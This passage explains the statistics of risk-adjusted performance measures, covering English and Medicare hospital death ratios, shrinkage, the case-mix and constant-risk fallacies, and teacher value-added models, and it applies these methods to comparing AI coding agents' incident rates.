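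| 30.6 | 0.70 to 1.43 | 0.69 to 1.44 |
| 100 | 0.82 to 1.22 | 0.80 to 1.24 |
| 2,400 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.11 |

The hospital with 36 deaths against 30.6 expected, a ratio of 1.18, is well inside its limits. The extra term more than doubles the width of the limits for a large trust but makes almost no difference for small hospitals. However, τ also includes real differences in care, so if the quality of care varied widely across the country, τ would be larger and fewer of the bad trusts would fall outside the limits.

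NHS England's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* (2026) reports that 11 of the 118 trusts had more deaths than expected in the year to March 2026, 8 had fewer and 99 were within their limits. Five of the 11 high trusts and seven of the 8 low ones had been outside their limits in the same direction a year earlier. Chance would seldom put the same trust outside its limits two years running, so most of these repeated results probably reflect something lasting about the trust. That could be its care, its patients or its record-keeping, which is why NHS England calls a high ratio a "smoke alarm" and not a measure of quality.

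### Shrinkage

A funnel plot leaves each hospital's ratio as it is and shows whether it is unusual. A hierarchical model changes the estimate itself. It assumes that hospitals' true ratios are spread around the average, estimates from the data how wide that spread is, and pulls each hospital's ratio towards the average. The pull, called shrinkage, is stronger for hospitals with less data. Approximately,

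ln(shrunk ratio) = k × ln(O/E), where k = τ² / (τ² + 1/E)

Here τ is the spread of the true ratios on a logarithmic scale, which might be 0.2 for a single illness. A hospital with 15 deaths against 10 expected has k = 0.29, so its ratio shrinks from 1.5 to 1.12. One with 1,500 deaths against 1,000 expected has k = 0.98, so its ratio shrinks only to 1.49.

The argument for shrinkage is that most extreme results at small hospitals are partly luck. An exactly average hospital with 10 expected deaths has an 8% chance of having 15 or more deaths. Among 1,000 such hospitals, about 80 would appear at least 50% worse than average by chance. If true ratios vary as the model assumes, the shrunk estimates will be closer to the truth on average than the raw ones.

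Critics object that shrinkage hides poor care at small hospitals. Suppose several thousand hospitals of all sizes include 100 small ones that each have 10 expected deaths and a true ratio of 1.5. Together, those 100 would have about 1,500 deaths where 1,000 were expected, an excess far too large to be luck. But the model estimates each hospital's ratio separately, and a typical one would get around 1.12, which is indistinguishable from average. The concern is realistic because hospitals that treat few patients with a given condition often do have higher death rates. Funnel plots have the same weakness, since a ratio of 1.5 is well within the limits for 10 expected deaths.

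One solution is to shrink each hospital's estimate towards the average for hospitals of its size instead of the average for all hospitals. The 100 hospitals' estimates would then stay close to 1.5. The analyst has to leave size out of the calculation of expected deaths, or the adjustment would hide any extra deaths associated with being small. The drawback is that a good small hospital gets a worse estimate because of how other small hospitals perform. That seems acceptable for a patient who wants the best guess about where to go, but not for a regulator deciding whether to punish a particular hospital.

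### The English and Medicare methods today

The English indicator, the SHMI, counts deaths in hospital and within 30 days of discharge. NHS England's *SHMI statistical model data* (2026) lists 144 models, one for each diagnosis group. The models adjust for age, gender, method and month of admission, other illnesses (scored with the Charlson index), the year of the data and, for newborns, birthweight. NHS England fits them to three years of data, then uses the latest year to calculate each trust's ratio of observed to expected deaths, which it publishes without shrinkage. NHS England's *About the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI)* warns that trusts should not be ranked by their ratios, and that the gap between observed and expected deaths is not a count of avoidable deaths.

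The ratio also depends on which patients it includes. Trusts differ in how they record emergency patients they treat and send home the same day, and the SHMI includes these patients only if the trust records them as ordinary admissions. Leaving them out may raise a trust's ratio, probably because they die less often than the models predict from their age and diagnosis. NHS England's *Reporting same day emergency care activity in the admitted patient care data* requires all trusts to record them as admissions by April 2027. NHS England expects a few trusts to change category as a result, without any change in how they treat patients.

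Medicare builds shrinkage into the figure it publishes. Its hierarchical model gives each hospital its own intercept (the b₀ in the logistic equation), pulled towards the average, and calculates a risk-standardised mortality rate:

(predicted deaths / expected deaths) × national death rate

The model calculates expected deaths from the hospital's patients and the average intercept, and predicted deaths from the same patients and the hospital's own intercept. Predicted deaths replace observed deaths in the O/E ratio, and the published rate is this new ratio times the national death rate. If the national rate is 10%, the small hospital whose ratio shrank from 1.5 to 1.12 gets a published rate of about 11.2% instead of 15%.

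Medicare publishes separate death rates for conditions such as pneumonia, heart failure and stroke. In 2025, it added a death rate for the whole hospital (Quality Reporting Center, 2025). This "hybrid" measure combines insurance claims with clinical data from patients' records. According to the eCQI Resource Center, which publishes the specifications for Medicare's electronic measures, the companion measure of readmissions uses each patient's first vital signs and basic laboratory results. The mortality measure uses the same kind of data.

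Medicare is also revising its stroke measure. *CMS weighs dropping some quality measures* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency proposed to use two years of data instead of three, include patients in Medicare's privately run plans, and refine the adjustment for how severe the stroke was. The Quality Reporting Center's summary of the final rule (2026) lists the stroke measure's revision among the adopted changes. Two years of data are more current but include fewer deaths to estimate from. The additional patients should partly make up for this.

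England's indicator has no comparable clinical data. NHS Digital's *Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI) is updated* (2019) explained that the national hospital records don't capture how severe a patient's condition is, and the current list of adjustments still includes no vital signs or test results. In a given month, the indicator therefore gives the same expected risk of death to two pneumonia patients with the same age, sex, other illnesses and type of admission, even if one arrives walking and the other unconscious.

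## Why can an adjusted hospital death rate still mislead?

An English hospital that admits more than its share of unconscious pneumonia patients may therefore have an O/E ratio above 1 even if its care is good. Blaming its care would be the case-mix adjustment fallacy, the mistake of attributing whatever the risk model leaves unexplained to quality of care. The constant-risk fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a factor the model does include, such as emergency admission, carries the same risk at every hospital. When that assumption is wrong, adjusted death rates can give a less accurate comparison than raw ones.

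In England, much of the argument about both errors concerned the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR), an older indicator than the SHMI. The HSMR is the O/E ratio multiplied by 100. The company Dr Foster Intelligence has published it since 2001, using a method from the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London.

### Labels that carry different risks

*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) uses two invented hospitals to show how adjustment can create a difference where none exists. Each hospital admits 1,000 patients at each level of a comorbidity score, which measures a patient's other illnesses. Both provide the same care, and 1,500 patients die at each hospital. But one hospital often fails to record other illnesses, which makes many of its patients' scores too low.

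| Comorbidity score | Risk of death | Patients, full records | Patients, sparse records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1,000 | 2,283 |
| 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 1,483 |
| 2 | 8% | 1,000 | 1,184 |
| 3 | 14% | 1,000 | 850 |
| 4 | 25% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 57% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Expected deaths | | 1,500 | 743 |
| Ratio (× 100) | | 100 | 202 |

The raw death counts correctly showed no difference between the hospitals, but the adjusted ratios make one look twice as deadly as the other. If both hospitals had kept equally sparse records, the adjustment would have been incomplete but would not have favoured either.

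A label can also mean different things at different hospitals, even when everyone records it accurately. Some hospitals admit many "walking wounded" as emergencies. Their emergency patients are less ill than those elsewhere, but the model assigns them the same high risk, which raises expected deaths and lowers the ratio of actual to expected deaths. This problem can arise with any factor that would change if the same patient went to a different hospital, which excludes age and sex.

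Mohammed and colleagues looked for such differences in about 286,000 admissions to four West Midlands hospitals between April 2005 and October 2007. The hospitals' HSMRs in the first year ranged from 88 to 143. The researchers started from Dr Foster's predicted risk for each patient and tested whether each factor affected the odds of death at each hospital by more or less than the model allowed. Sex and deprivation showed no significant difference, and age only a tiny one. For each extra point of comorbidity, the odds ranged from 8% below to 7% above what the model allowed, depending on the hospital and year, which amounts to 39% below to 50% above over the full six points. For emergency admission, the odds were between 38% and 355% above what the model allowed.

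Differences in record-keeping are a convincing explanation for the comorbidity result. The hospital with the lowest HSMR recorded the most diagnoses per patient and had the highest average comorbidity score, but its death rate, lengths of stay and share of emergencies gave no sign that its patients were sicker. As all four hospitals recorded more diagnoses over time, the differences between them shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

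The explanation for emergency admissions is weaker. Mohammed and colleagues point to patients whose stay began and ended on the same day, who made up between 10.4% and 20.4% of emergencies depending on the hospital and year. Of these patients, 4.6% died, compared with 10.7% of emergency patients who stayed longer. At those rates, moving from the lowest same-day share to the highest would reduce the emergency death rate only from 10.1% to 9.5%, so same-day patients alone can't explain a gap as wide as 38% to 355%. Poor emergency care at some hospitals could also produce such a gap, and the ratio should then reflect it. Mohammed and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can separate these explanations.

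In *Monitoring mortality* (2009), Aylin, Bottle and Jarman of the Dr Foster Unit replied that the size of the effect is what matters, and called the example of the two hospitals extreme and artificial. Later evidence partly supports them. According to *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (2013), leaving out comorbidity altogether changes the HSMR by more than 5 points in only 16% of trusts. But Jarman, Aylin and Bottle, in *Hospital standardized mortality ratios*, found that even modest changes could move a significant minority of hospitals across a control limit. The distortion from comorbidity records is probably small for most trusts, but it can determine whether a trust near the limit counts as an outlier.

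The SHMI adjusts for comorbidity and type of admission. Campbell, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Developing a summary hospital mortality index*, could not test whether these factors carry different risks at different hospitals, because their models left out the hospital. One remedy is to use measurements instead of labels. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores* (2013) describes two identical unconscious stroke patients, one recorded as having a stroke and the other as having fainted. Their blood tests would normally be the same despite the different diagnoses. Medicare's use of laboratory results and vital signs should therefore help with this problem as well as with missing information about severity.

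### A ratio that rose without more deaths

In 2009/10, the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR) of a trust in Shropshire rose from 99 to 118, which marked it as a high-mortality trust. *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio* (Mohammed and Stevens, 2013) plotted the trust's observed and expected deaths separately for each month over three years. Observed deaths had stayed fairly stable at both of the trust's hospitals, but expected deaths had fallen.

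Most of the rise came from Telford, where the ratio went from 105 to 130. With the same number of deaths, that means expected deaths fell by about 19%. Either Telford's patients had become less ill and were dying more often than they should, or the model was underestimating their risk. Patients' average age and the share of emergencies had barely changed, and patients were staying longer, which doesn't suggest they were healthier. But the hospital was recording fewer diagnoses per patient, which lowered patients' comorbidity scores. Mohammed and Stevens conclude that sparser records caused some of the rise, though they can't say how much. The trust's own review of case notes had found no significant concerns about care.

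Shrewsbury's ratio rose from 95 to 110 even though the hospital was recording more diagnoses, so sparser records can't explain the rise. Another possible cause is improvement at other hospitals, because the HSMR compares each hospital with the national average for that year. A hospital whose death rate stays the same while others improve will have fewer expected deaths and a higher ratio. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* reports that the figure for England as a whole fell from 115 in 2002 to 67 in 2011, or about 6% a year. At that pace, national improvement would account for about a third of Telford's fall in expected deaths and a somewhat larger share of Shrewsbury's.

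### Patients who come back

An admission, like an emergency, can mean different things at different hospitals. The HSMR treats every admission as a separate risk of death. If one hospital admits a patient once for tests and again for treatment, while another does both in a single stay, the first hospital's expected deaths rise twice for much the same risk.

Van den Bosch, Kelder and Wagner (2011), in *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients*, followed 240,662 patients at six Dutch hospitals over five years. The average number of readmissions per patient varied twofold between hospitals, and threefold for cancer. The hospital with the most readmissions had the lowest mortality ratio, 65, while one of the two with the fewest had the highest, 114. One patient's seven admissions in six months added 3.1 expected deaths, although a patient can die only once. At the same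 hospital, 174 patients each contributed more than one expected death, for a total of 232, but only 75 of them died.

These figures probably exaggerate the bias. A patient's total can usually exceed 1 only if the patient survives several dangerous admissions, so even a perfect model would show fewer deaths than expected among the 174. The same problem affects the study's main result. The ratio was 127 for patients admitted once in the five years and 35 for those admitted more than 20 times, but patients who die during their first stay can't be readmitted. When van den Bosch and colleagues instead grouped admissions by their order for each patient (first, second, third and so on), the ratios were all between 90 and 99.

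A larger study, *Variations in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (van den Bosch, Spreeuwenberg and Wagner, 2012), adjusted for how often each patient was admitted over five years. This changed the ratios of 70 Dutch hospitals by between −12% and +11%. Four of the 23 hospitals with significantly high ratios no longer had them, and four other hospitals now did. But this adjustment also depends on later admissions, which only survivors can have, so the size of the bias remains uncertain. The English HSMR avoids the problem by adjusting for emergency admissions in the previous year, which are known when the patient arrives.

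### How many of the extra deaths were avoidable?

Even if every label meant the same thing everywhere, a high ratio could still reflect illness that the records miss. *The impact of disease severity adjustment on hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2019) tested this for strokes. Adjusting for other illnesses but not for the severity of the stroke produced 23 outliers. Adding severity also produced 23, but only 17 were outliers under both methods. Each method found five services with higher death rates than expected, and three of these were the same under both.

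A more direct test is to have doctors read the notes of patients who died. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), experienced doctors reviewed 100 deaths at each of 34 English trusts. They judged that 123 of the 3,400 deaths, or 3.6%, were more likely than not to have been avoidable. If that is right, avoidable deaths can seldom change a hospital's ratio by much. An otherwise average hospital would need six times the average number of avoidable deaths to reach an HSMR of 118 through those deaths alone.

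Hogan and colleagues found that an HSMR 10 points higher was associated with an increase of only 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths judged avoidable (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 0.7). If all the extra deaths had been avoidable, a rise in the HSMR from 100 to 110 would have increased that share by almost nine points, from 3.6% to 12.4%. The result for the SHMI was similar. Pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately about which deaths were avoidable, and errors in these judgments can make a real link look weaker. Reviewers could also easily have looked up a trust's ratio, and knowing it would tend to make the link look stronger.

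*The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital* (2017) cites modelling by Girling and colleagues, in which the ratio is a poor guide to preventable deaths unless they make up at least 15% of all deaths. A short calculation shows why. Suppose hospitals' death rates have a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and risk adjustment explains 80% of the variance. Suppose also that 6% of deaths are preventable, and that the rate of preventable deaths has a standard deviation of 40% of its own average. The share of the remaining variance due to preventable deaths is then

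(0.06 × 0.4)² / (0.2² × 0.2) = 7%

Using Hogan and colleagues' 3.6% instead of 6% lowers the share to under 3%, and using 15% raises it to 45%. At 7%, fewer than one in ten of the hospitals in the worst 2.5% by ratio would also be in the worst 2.5% for preventable deaths. The 40% is the least certain input because it comes from data on preventable harm in general.

Case-note review can't easily replace the ratio. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, criticised a government plan to rank English hospitals by reviewing 2,000 deaths a year. Reviewers would examine about 14 deaths at each of about 140 trusts, and on average only about 0.5 of those 14 would be avoidable.

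### Mid Staffordshire

Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, accept that much of the variation in these ratios has causes other than preventable deaths, but they defend the ratio as a screening tool that hospitals should use alongside other measures. A hospital can break a high ratio down by diagnosis, check its data, examine how it treats the patients concerned and, if necessary, read their notes. In a comment posted online with the paper, they add that for screening it doesn't matter whether a ratio is 118 or 122.

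Their main example is the Mid Staffordshire trust, one of the four in Mohammed and colleagues' study. In April 2007, Dr Foster published an HSMR of 127 for the trust. The trust set up a group to investigate its mortality, but put much of its effort into checking whether poor records explained the figure. The regulator, relying largely on the trust's self-assessment, gave it satisfactory ratings. After further mortality alerts and a campaign by local people, the regulator investigated emergency care in 2008 and found poor standards that had led to unnecessary deaths. The HSMR had been a better warning than the official ratings. In Mohammed and colleagues' study, the emergency patients whose odds of death were 355% above what the model allowed were also treated at Mid Staffordshire, in 2006/07, so poor care may explain part of that figure.

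The ratio was much less useful for tracking what happened next. It fell steadily from a peak of 138 in early 2006, although the trust's raw death rate rose slightly until early 2008. Expected deaths had increased, at least partly because the trust recorded more illnesses, and its average comorbidity score rose from 2.8 in 2006/07 to 4.7 in 2008/09. Observed deaths fell sharply from the second quarter of 2008, but Bottle and colleagues think better care alone could not explain the whole drop. According to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*, Dr Foster's 2009 guide listed Mid Staffordshire among the five most improved hospitals at about the time the regulator was calling it "appalling".

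The trust was probably right that its records understated how ill its patients were, but its care was also poor. Its mistake was to treat the problem with its records as an answer to the problem with its care. We can't tell from one hospital how often a high ratio points to a real problem. Bottle and colleagues report that 59 of 149 English trusts fell outside the control limits in 2008/09, when chance alone would have put fewer than one there. As with the SHMI, the cause need not be poor care. Hogan and colleagues argue that nobody should use the ratio even as a "smoke alarm" until someone has shown that it works as one. Dr Foster had claimed that the ratio could do more than screen hospitals, describing it in 2007 as "an effective way to measure and compare clinical performance, safety and quality". On this evidence, a high ratio is a fair reason to look at a hospital's care as well as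 its records, but a normal ratio gives little reassurance about that care.

### The same errors with agents

Suppose two firms label some of their agents' tasks "refactoring", which means restructuring code without changing what it does. At one firm this is mostly renaming variables, and at the other it is mostly splitting up an old payment system. Assuming the label carries the same risk at both firms is the constant-risk fallacy, and it will make the second firm's agent look worse than it is. Even if the label covers the same work at both firms, an agent may have more incidents than expected because its firm's test servers are unreliable or its users give vague instructions. Blaming the agent for those incidents would be the case-mix adjustment fallacy.

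## What do the methods for judging teachers add?

Hospital models rely mainly on labels such as "stroke" or "emergency", and patients with the same label can have very different risks. Schools have better information, because most pupils took a similar test a year earlier. A teacher's value-added is the teacher's estimated effect on pupils' scores beyond what their earlier scores predict. This method uses each pupil's own history as the baseline, so the analyst doesn't need to know why a pupil was doing well or badly.

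### From test scores to value-added

A value-added model divides a pupil's score into four parts:

score = βX + μ + θ + ε

X stands for last year's scores and other facts about the pupil, and β for the weights on them. μ is the teacher's effect, θ is anything that affected the whole class that year (the standard example is a dog barking during the test), and ε is everything else about the pupil. Scores are in standard deviations, with the average pupil at zero.

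*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013) first estimates β by comparing pupils who had the same teacher. If better teachers tend to get higher-scoring pupils, comparing pupils across teachers would attribute some of the teachers' effect to the pupils' earlier scores. Hospital models that leave out the hospital can make the same error. The choice of comparison matters little in schools, where the two approaches give estimates with a correlation of 0.98, because pupils differ much more within classes than between them. It could matter more for agents like A and B, whose work overlaps less.

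The next step is to subtract each pupil's predicted score from the actual one and average these differences, or residuals, by teacher. Suppose the prediction is simply 0.7 times last year's score:

| Pupil | Last year | Predicted | Actual | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.34 | +0.20 |
| 2 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.16 | +0.40 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.70 | −0.60 | +0.10 |
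| 5 | −1.50 | −1.05 | −0.90 | +0.15 |
| Average | −0.70 | −0.49 | −0.34 | +0.15 |

These pupils scored well below average, but 0.15 above what their earlier scores predicted.

The last step is shrinkage, as in Medicare's death rates. The analyst multiplies the average residual by its reliability, which for a teacher with T classes of n pupils is

reliability = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + (σ_θ² + σ_ε²/n) / T)

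where the σ's are the standard deviations of μ, θ and ε. If these are 0.15, 0.14 and 0.5, one class of 25 gives a reliability of 0.43, and an average residual of 0.15 shrinks to 0.06. Four such classes give a reliability of 0.75 and an estimate of 0.11. But a single class of 100 gives only 0.50, because a barking dog disturbs all 100 pupils at once. For the same reason, 1,000 tasks that an agent did for one client in one week say less about the agent than 1,000 tasks spread over many clients and months.

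Pupils' past test scores explain most of the variation in their current scores, and other facts about them add little. Rothstein (2009) analysed the reading scores of about 49,000 fifth-graders (aged 10 or 11) in North Carolina in *Student Sorting and Bias in Value-Added Estimation*. The previous year's reading score explained 63.5% of the variation in scores within schools. Adding older reading scores and three maths scores raised this to 69.3%. Adding another 28 facts, including race, parents' education and hours of television, raised it only to 69.6%.

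How the model uses that history also matters. Many school systems credited the teacher with each pupil's gain over last year's score. But a pupil who gains unusually much in one year tends to gain less in the next, partly because some of the first gain was luck. In Rothstein's data, a fourth-grade gain one standard deviation above average was followed by a fifth-grade gain about 0.4 standard deviations below average. A teacher who gets a class of such pupils will look worse than they are. Rothstein estimated that the variance of the bias in gain-based estimates was about half the variance of teachers' true effects. Estimating the weight on last year's score from the data, as in the table, cut this share to 13%, and adding two older scores nearly eliminated the bias. These figures assume that schools assign pupils to teachers using only information in the data.

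### Can a teacher affect last year's scores?

Schools probably use other information too. Principals may group pupils of similar ability, give struggling readers to the teacher who is best at teaching reading, or send troublemakers to a teacher they would like to see leave. Parents lobby for the teachers they prefer. If a teacher gets pupils year after year who are about to do better or worse than their earlier scores predict, the model will attribute the difference to the teacher. More data won't correct this error, because it is the same every year.

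In *Teacher Quality in Educational Production* (2010), the economist Jesse Rothstein proposed a way to check whether schools assign pupils to teachers at random. A fifth-grade teacher can't affect what pupils learned in fourth grade, so the analyst uses the model to estimate fifth-grade teachers' "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade gains. If assignment is random, these effects should be zero, apart from chance. If they differ from zero by more than chance would explain, pupils who had been gaining more or less than others ended up with particular teachers. That biases estimates of how much teachers affect their pupils' gains in the current year if past gains also predict future ones and the model doesn't account for it.

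In Rothstein's 2009 analysis, fifth-grade teachers' estimated "effects" on their pupils' fourth-grade gains, which they could not have influenced, were far from zero. These effects had a standard deviation of 0.080 after allowing for sampling error, compared with 0.107 for the teachers' estimated effects on fifth-grade gains. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of −0.35, so the teachers who looked best tended to have pupils who had gained little the year before and could be expected to recover.

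Allowing for each pupil's usual pace of learning doesn't fix this, because schools seem to respond to how a pupil did recently, which a fixed allowance can't capture. If the only problem were that some pupils always learn faster than others, fifth-grade teachers would have the same "effects" on third-grade gains as on fourth-grade ones, but the two sets of effects had a correlation of −0.36.

However, Goldhaber and Chaplin found in *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"* that the test can produce large "effects" of future teachers even when pupils are assigned at random. They also showed that sorting doesn't have to cause bias. For example, if a school sorts pupils entirely by last year's score, a model that adjusts properly for that score will still be fair to the teachers. A failed test is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how large any bias is.

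### When teachers move

To measure the bias, Chetty and colleagues asked what would happen if a school assigned pupils at random. Suppose one teacher's value-added estimate is 1 unit higher than another's, and pupils randomly assigned to the first teacher would score λ units higher on average than those assigned to the second. The forecast bias is 1 − λ. If λ is 1, the estimates are right on average. If λ is 0.6, 40% of a typical estimated difference between teachers isn't due to the teachers.

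They estimated λ from ordinary staff changes. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, one teacher leaves, and the replacement's value-added estimate is 0.3 higher. With no forecast bias, the grade's average score should rise by 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Because the comparison uses whole grades, it doesn't matter which pupils got which teacher. The value-added estimates come from other years, so a lucky class can't raise both the teacher's estimate and the result it is supposed to predict.

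Such changes are common. From one year to the next, about 30% of teachers moved to another grade in the same school, 6% moved to another school in the district, and 6% left the district. The data covered about 2.5 million children in New York City and 18 million test scores from 1989 to 2009. Chetty and colleagues estimated a forecast bias of 2.6%, with a 95% confidence interval that extended up to 9.1%. The bias exceeded 40% when the model included no earlier scores, and was 5% when it adjusted only for a pupil's own earlier scores.

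They also linked most of the pupils to their parents' tax records. Omitting parents' income, marital status and other such facts from the model caused a bias of at most 0.3%. Richer children score higher, but they had also scored higher the year before, so the earlier scores captured most of the difference.

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got almost the same result, a λ of 1.03. He then applied his earlier idea to the staff changes. When a grade's teachers improved by 1 unit, the scores its pupils had earned the year before, under other teachers, were 0.144 units higher, when they should have been no higher. Grades that got better teachers also seemed to get better-prepared pupils. After he allowed for this and included classrooms that the original method left out, his preferred estimate of λ fell to about 0.85, a forecast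 bias of 15%.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in a reply also called *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, called the 0.144 an artefact. Some teachers had moved up a grade and had taught the same pupils the year before, so those pupils' scores had helped to determine the teachers' estimates. Excluding such teachers in New York reduced the coefficient on earlier scores from 0.171 to 0.052, which was not statistically significant, and barely changed the estimate of λ. Chetty and his co-authors also produced the same pattern in simulated data with no sorting.

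But Rothstein found a similar, smaller pattern when he replaced earlier scores with predictions from race, free school meals and other facts that no teacher can change. Shared test data can't explain that pattern. Chetty and colleagues reply that they found no such pattern with parents' income in New York. Both could be right about their own data, in which case the size of the bias depends on how local schools assign pupils and teachers.

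The two sides also disagree about how much a bias of 15% matters. Chetty and colleagues point out that by every estimate, including Rothstein's, at least 86% of the differences in value-added are real. A district that used the estimates to choose teachers would get most of the benefit it expected. Rothstein is concerned about individual teachers. If the bias in a teacher's estimate is unrelated to the teacher's true effect, then

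λ = V(true effects) / (V(true effects) + V(bias))

where V is the variance. With λ at 0.85, the variance of the bias is 18% of the variance of true effects. If better teachers tend to get pupils who make them look worse, it could be about 35%. The errors would be largest for teachers with unusual classes, such as those who always get the most disruptive pupils. Chetty and colleagues agree that their method can't measure errors in individual teachers' estimates. The movers design therefore gives good support for using value-added to choose among many teachers, but weaker support for punishing a particular one.

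### Assigning classes at random

Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger ran the first experiment of this kind, published in 2008. They estimated teachers' value-added in Los Angeles from earlier years, then randomly assigned classes within 78 pairs of teachers. The estimates that adjusted for students' earlier scores predicted the results without detectable bias, but the experiment had too few classes to rule out moderate bias.

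*Have We Identified Effective Teachers?* (Kane, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2013) reports on a much larger study, the Measures of Effective Teaching project, which the Gates Foundation funded. In 2009–10, the researchers rated teachers by combining value-added with scores for videotaped lessons and surveys of pupils, giving value-added the most weight. The next year, schools drew up class lists for groups of teachers who taught the same subject and grade, and the researchers assigned the lists at random. The main sample had 1,181 teachers of pupils aged about 9 to 14 in six school districts.

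Many pupils didn't stay where the researchers put them. Some changed schools or classes, and some schools ignored the assignments. The share who remained with their assigned teacher all year ranged from 27% in Memphis to 66% in Dallas. Comparing pupils by the teacher they actually had would have brought the sorting back, so the researchers used only the random assignment:

λ = (effect of the assigned teacher's rating on pupils' scores) / (effect of the assigned teacher's rating on the actual teacher's rating)

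Suppose being assigned to a teacher rated 0.10 higher raised pupils' scores by only 0.029. If so many pupils moved that their actual teachers were rated only 0.03 higher on average, λ is 0.029 / 0.03 = 0.97. Dividing by the assigned difference of 0.10 would instead give 0.29 and wrongly suggest a large bias. In the experiment, about 30% of the assigned difference in ratings remained after pupils moved.

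According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, pupils gained 0.96 units on state tests for each unit the ratings predicted. They gained 0.66 units on other tests, which asked for more explanation and written answers. On average, the ratings predicted gains on the tests used to calculate them almost exactly, but they predicted broader learning less accurately.

The experiment included only teachers whose principals thought they could teach any class in their group, so it can't show whether the ratings are fair to teachers with very unusual classes. It also compared teachers only within schools. Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, in *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates*, provide some evidence on comparisons between schools. They applied the movers design in Los Angeles and found that a teacher's estimate from one school predicted results in another without bias, even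 when the schools had very different average scores.

### Right on average but unstable

An unbiased estimate can still be too noisy to rely on. In Chetty and colleagues' data, a primary school teacher's average residuals in maths had a correlation of 0.43 from one year to the next. If the residuals are normally distributed, a teacher who is above average this year has only a 64% chance of being above average next year. The correlation fell to 0.25 over a gap of seven years, which suggests that teachers' true effects change as well. Estimates for English were noisier. Kane and colleagues had to multiply an English teacher's value-added estimate by just 0.12 to predict the teacher's results with pupils aged about 11 to 14 in another year.

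In a 2014 statement on value-added models, the American Statistical Association noted that most studies attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in pupils' test scores to teachers, and that most opportunities to improve education lie in system-level conditions. Teachers, like agents A and B, can differ substantially while explaining little of the variation, so these figures don't show that teachers make little difference, as critics of value-added often claim. Chetty and colleagues estimate that teachers who each added 0.1 standard deviations more, from kindergarten to eighth grade, would raise eighth-grade scores by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to offset a difference of more than $50,000 in family income. But any one teacher's effect is hard to measure when teachers explain a small share of the variation.

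### Houston and after

Nearly every American state reformed its teacher evaluations between 2008 and 2014, as Kane and Staiger note, and many added pupils' test results. Houston went further than most by using value-added scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret.

Houston's teachers' union sued over the scores in 2014. Three years later, a federal judge rejected the argument that they were too inaccurate to use, but allowed a claim about fair procedure to go to trial because teachers could lose their jobs over scores that neither they nor the district could check. The judge was also troubled that the district wouldn't promptly correct an error in one teacher's score because the correction could change everyone else's. The district settled in October 2017 and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't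 verify. John Friedman, who co-wrote the New York study, had been an expert witness for the district, as Chetty and colleagues disclose.

Developers may lose contracts over an agent's adjusted incident rate and will want to check it, even though the agent itself has no right to a fair hearing. The problem with corrections would also arise if expected incidents were calculated from a small group of agents being compared with one another, because reclassifying one agent's tasks would change every other agent's ratio.

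Some states have since stopped requiring teacher evaluations to include a measure of pupils' progress. The Every Student Succeeds Act of December 2015 ended federal pressure on states to evaluate teachers by test results. The National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, counted 43 states with this requirement in 2015, 34 in 2019 and 30 in 2022. Many of these measures are simpler than value-added, so the number of states that require value-added itself is smaller.

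### Applying this to agents

An operator can often use the history of the same user or code repository as a baseline. In the earlier example of two firms with "refactoring" tasks, suppose these tasks had gone wrong 3% of the time at one firm and 12% at the other before a new agent arrived. The analyst could see from this history a difference between the firms that isn't visible from the label. The analyst would have to allow for how good the previous agents were, since an agent that replaces an excellent one would be judged against an unfairly low baseline incident rate.

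Subtracting the old rate would repeat the mistake of the gain-based models. Suppose a repository usually has 12 incidents a month, and the firm replaces its agent after a month with 20. If incidents then return to 12, the new agent will seem to have cut them by 40%, even though it is no better than the old one.

Rothstein's test can be applied to agents almost unchanged. Before crediting or blaming B for its adjusted rate, an analyst can apply the same adjustment to B's repositories for a period before B arrived. If they had 26 incidents a month over a long period when the model predicted 20, either the work there is harder than the model predicts, in which case the excess would also raise B's adjusted rate, or the earlier agents were worse. Goldhaber and Chaplin's criticism applies here too, so the result is a warning, not a measure of the bias. The analyst must also not have already used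 the earlier incidents to estimate B's performance or the repository's baseline.

Assigning some tasks at random gives the most direct check. On an equal mix of easy and hard tasks, the rates in the first table predict that A will fail 11.5% of the time and B 8.5%, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the gap on randomly assigned tasks is only 1.5 points, λ is 0.5 and half of the predicted difference came from something other than the agents. Distinguishing a 3-point gap from a 1.5-point gap with reasonable confidence would take roughly 3,200 tasks per agent. Each task should count toward the rate of the agent it was randomly assigned to, even if a user or manager later moves it to another agent, for the same reason that the Gates-funded researchers kept to their original assignments.

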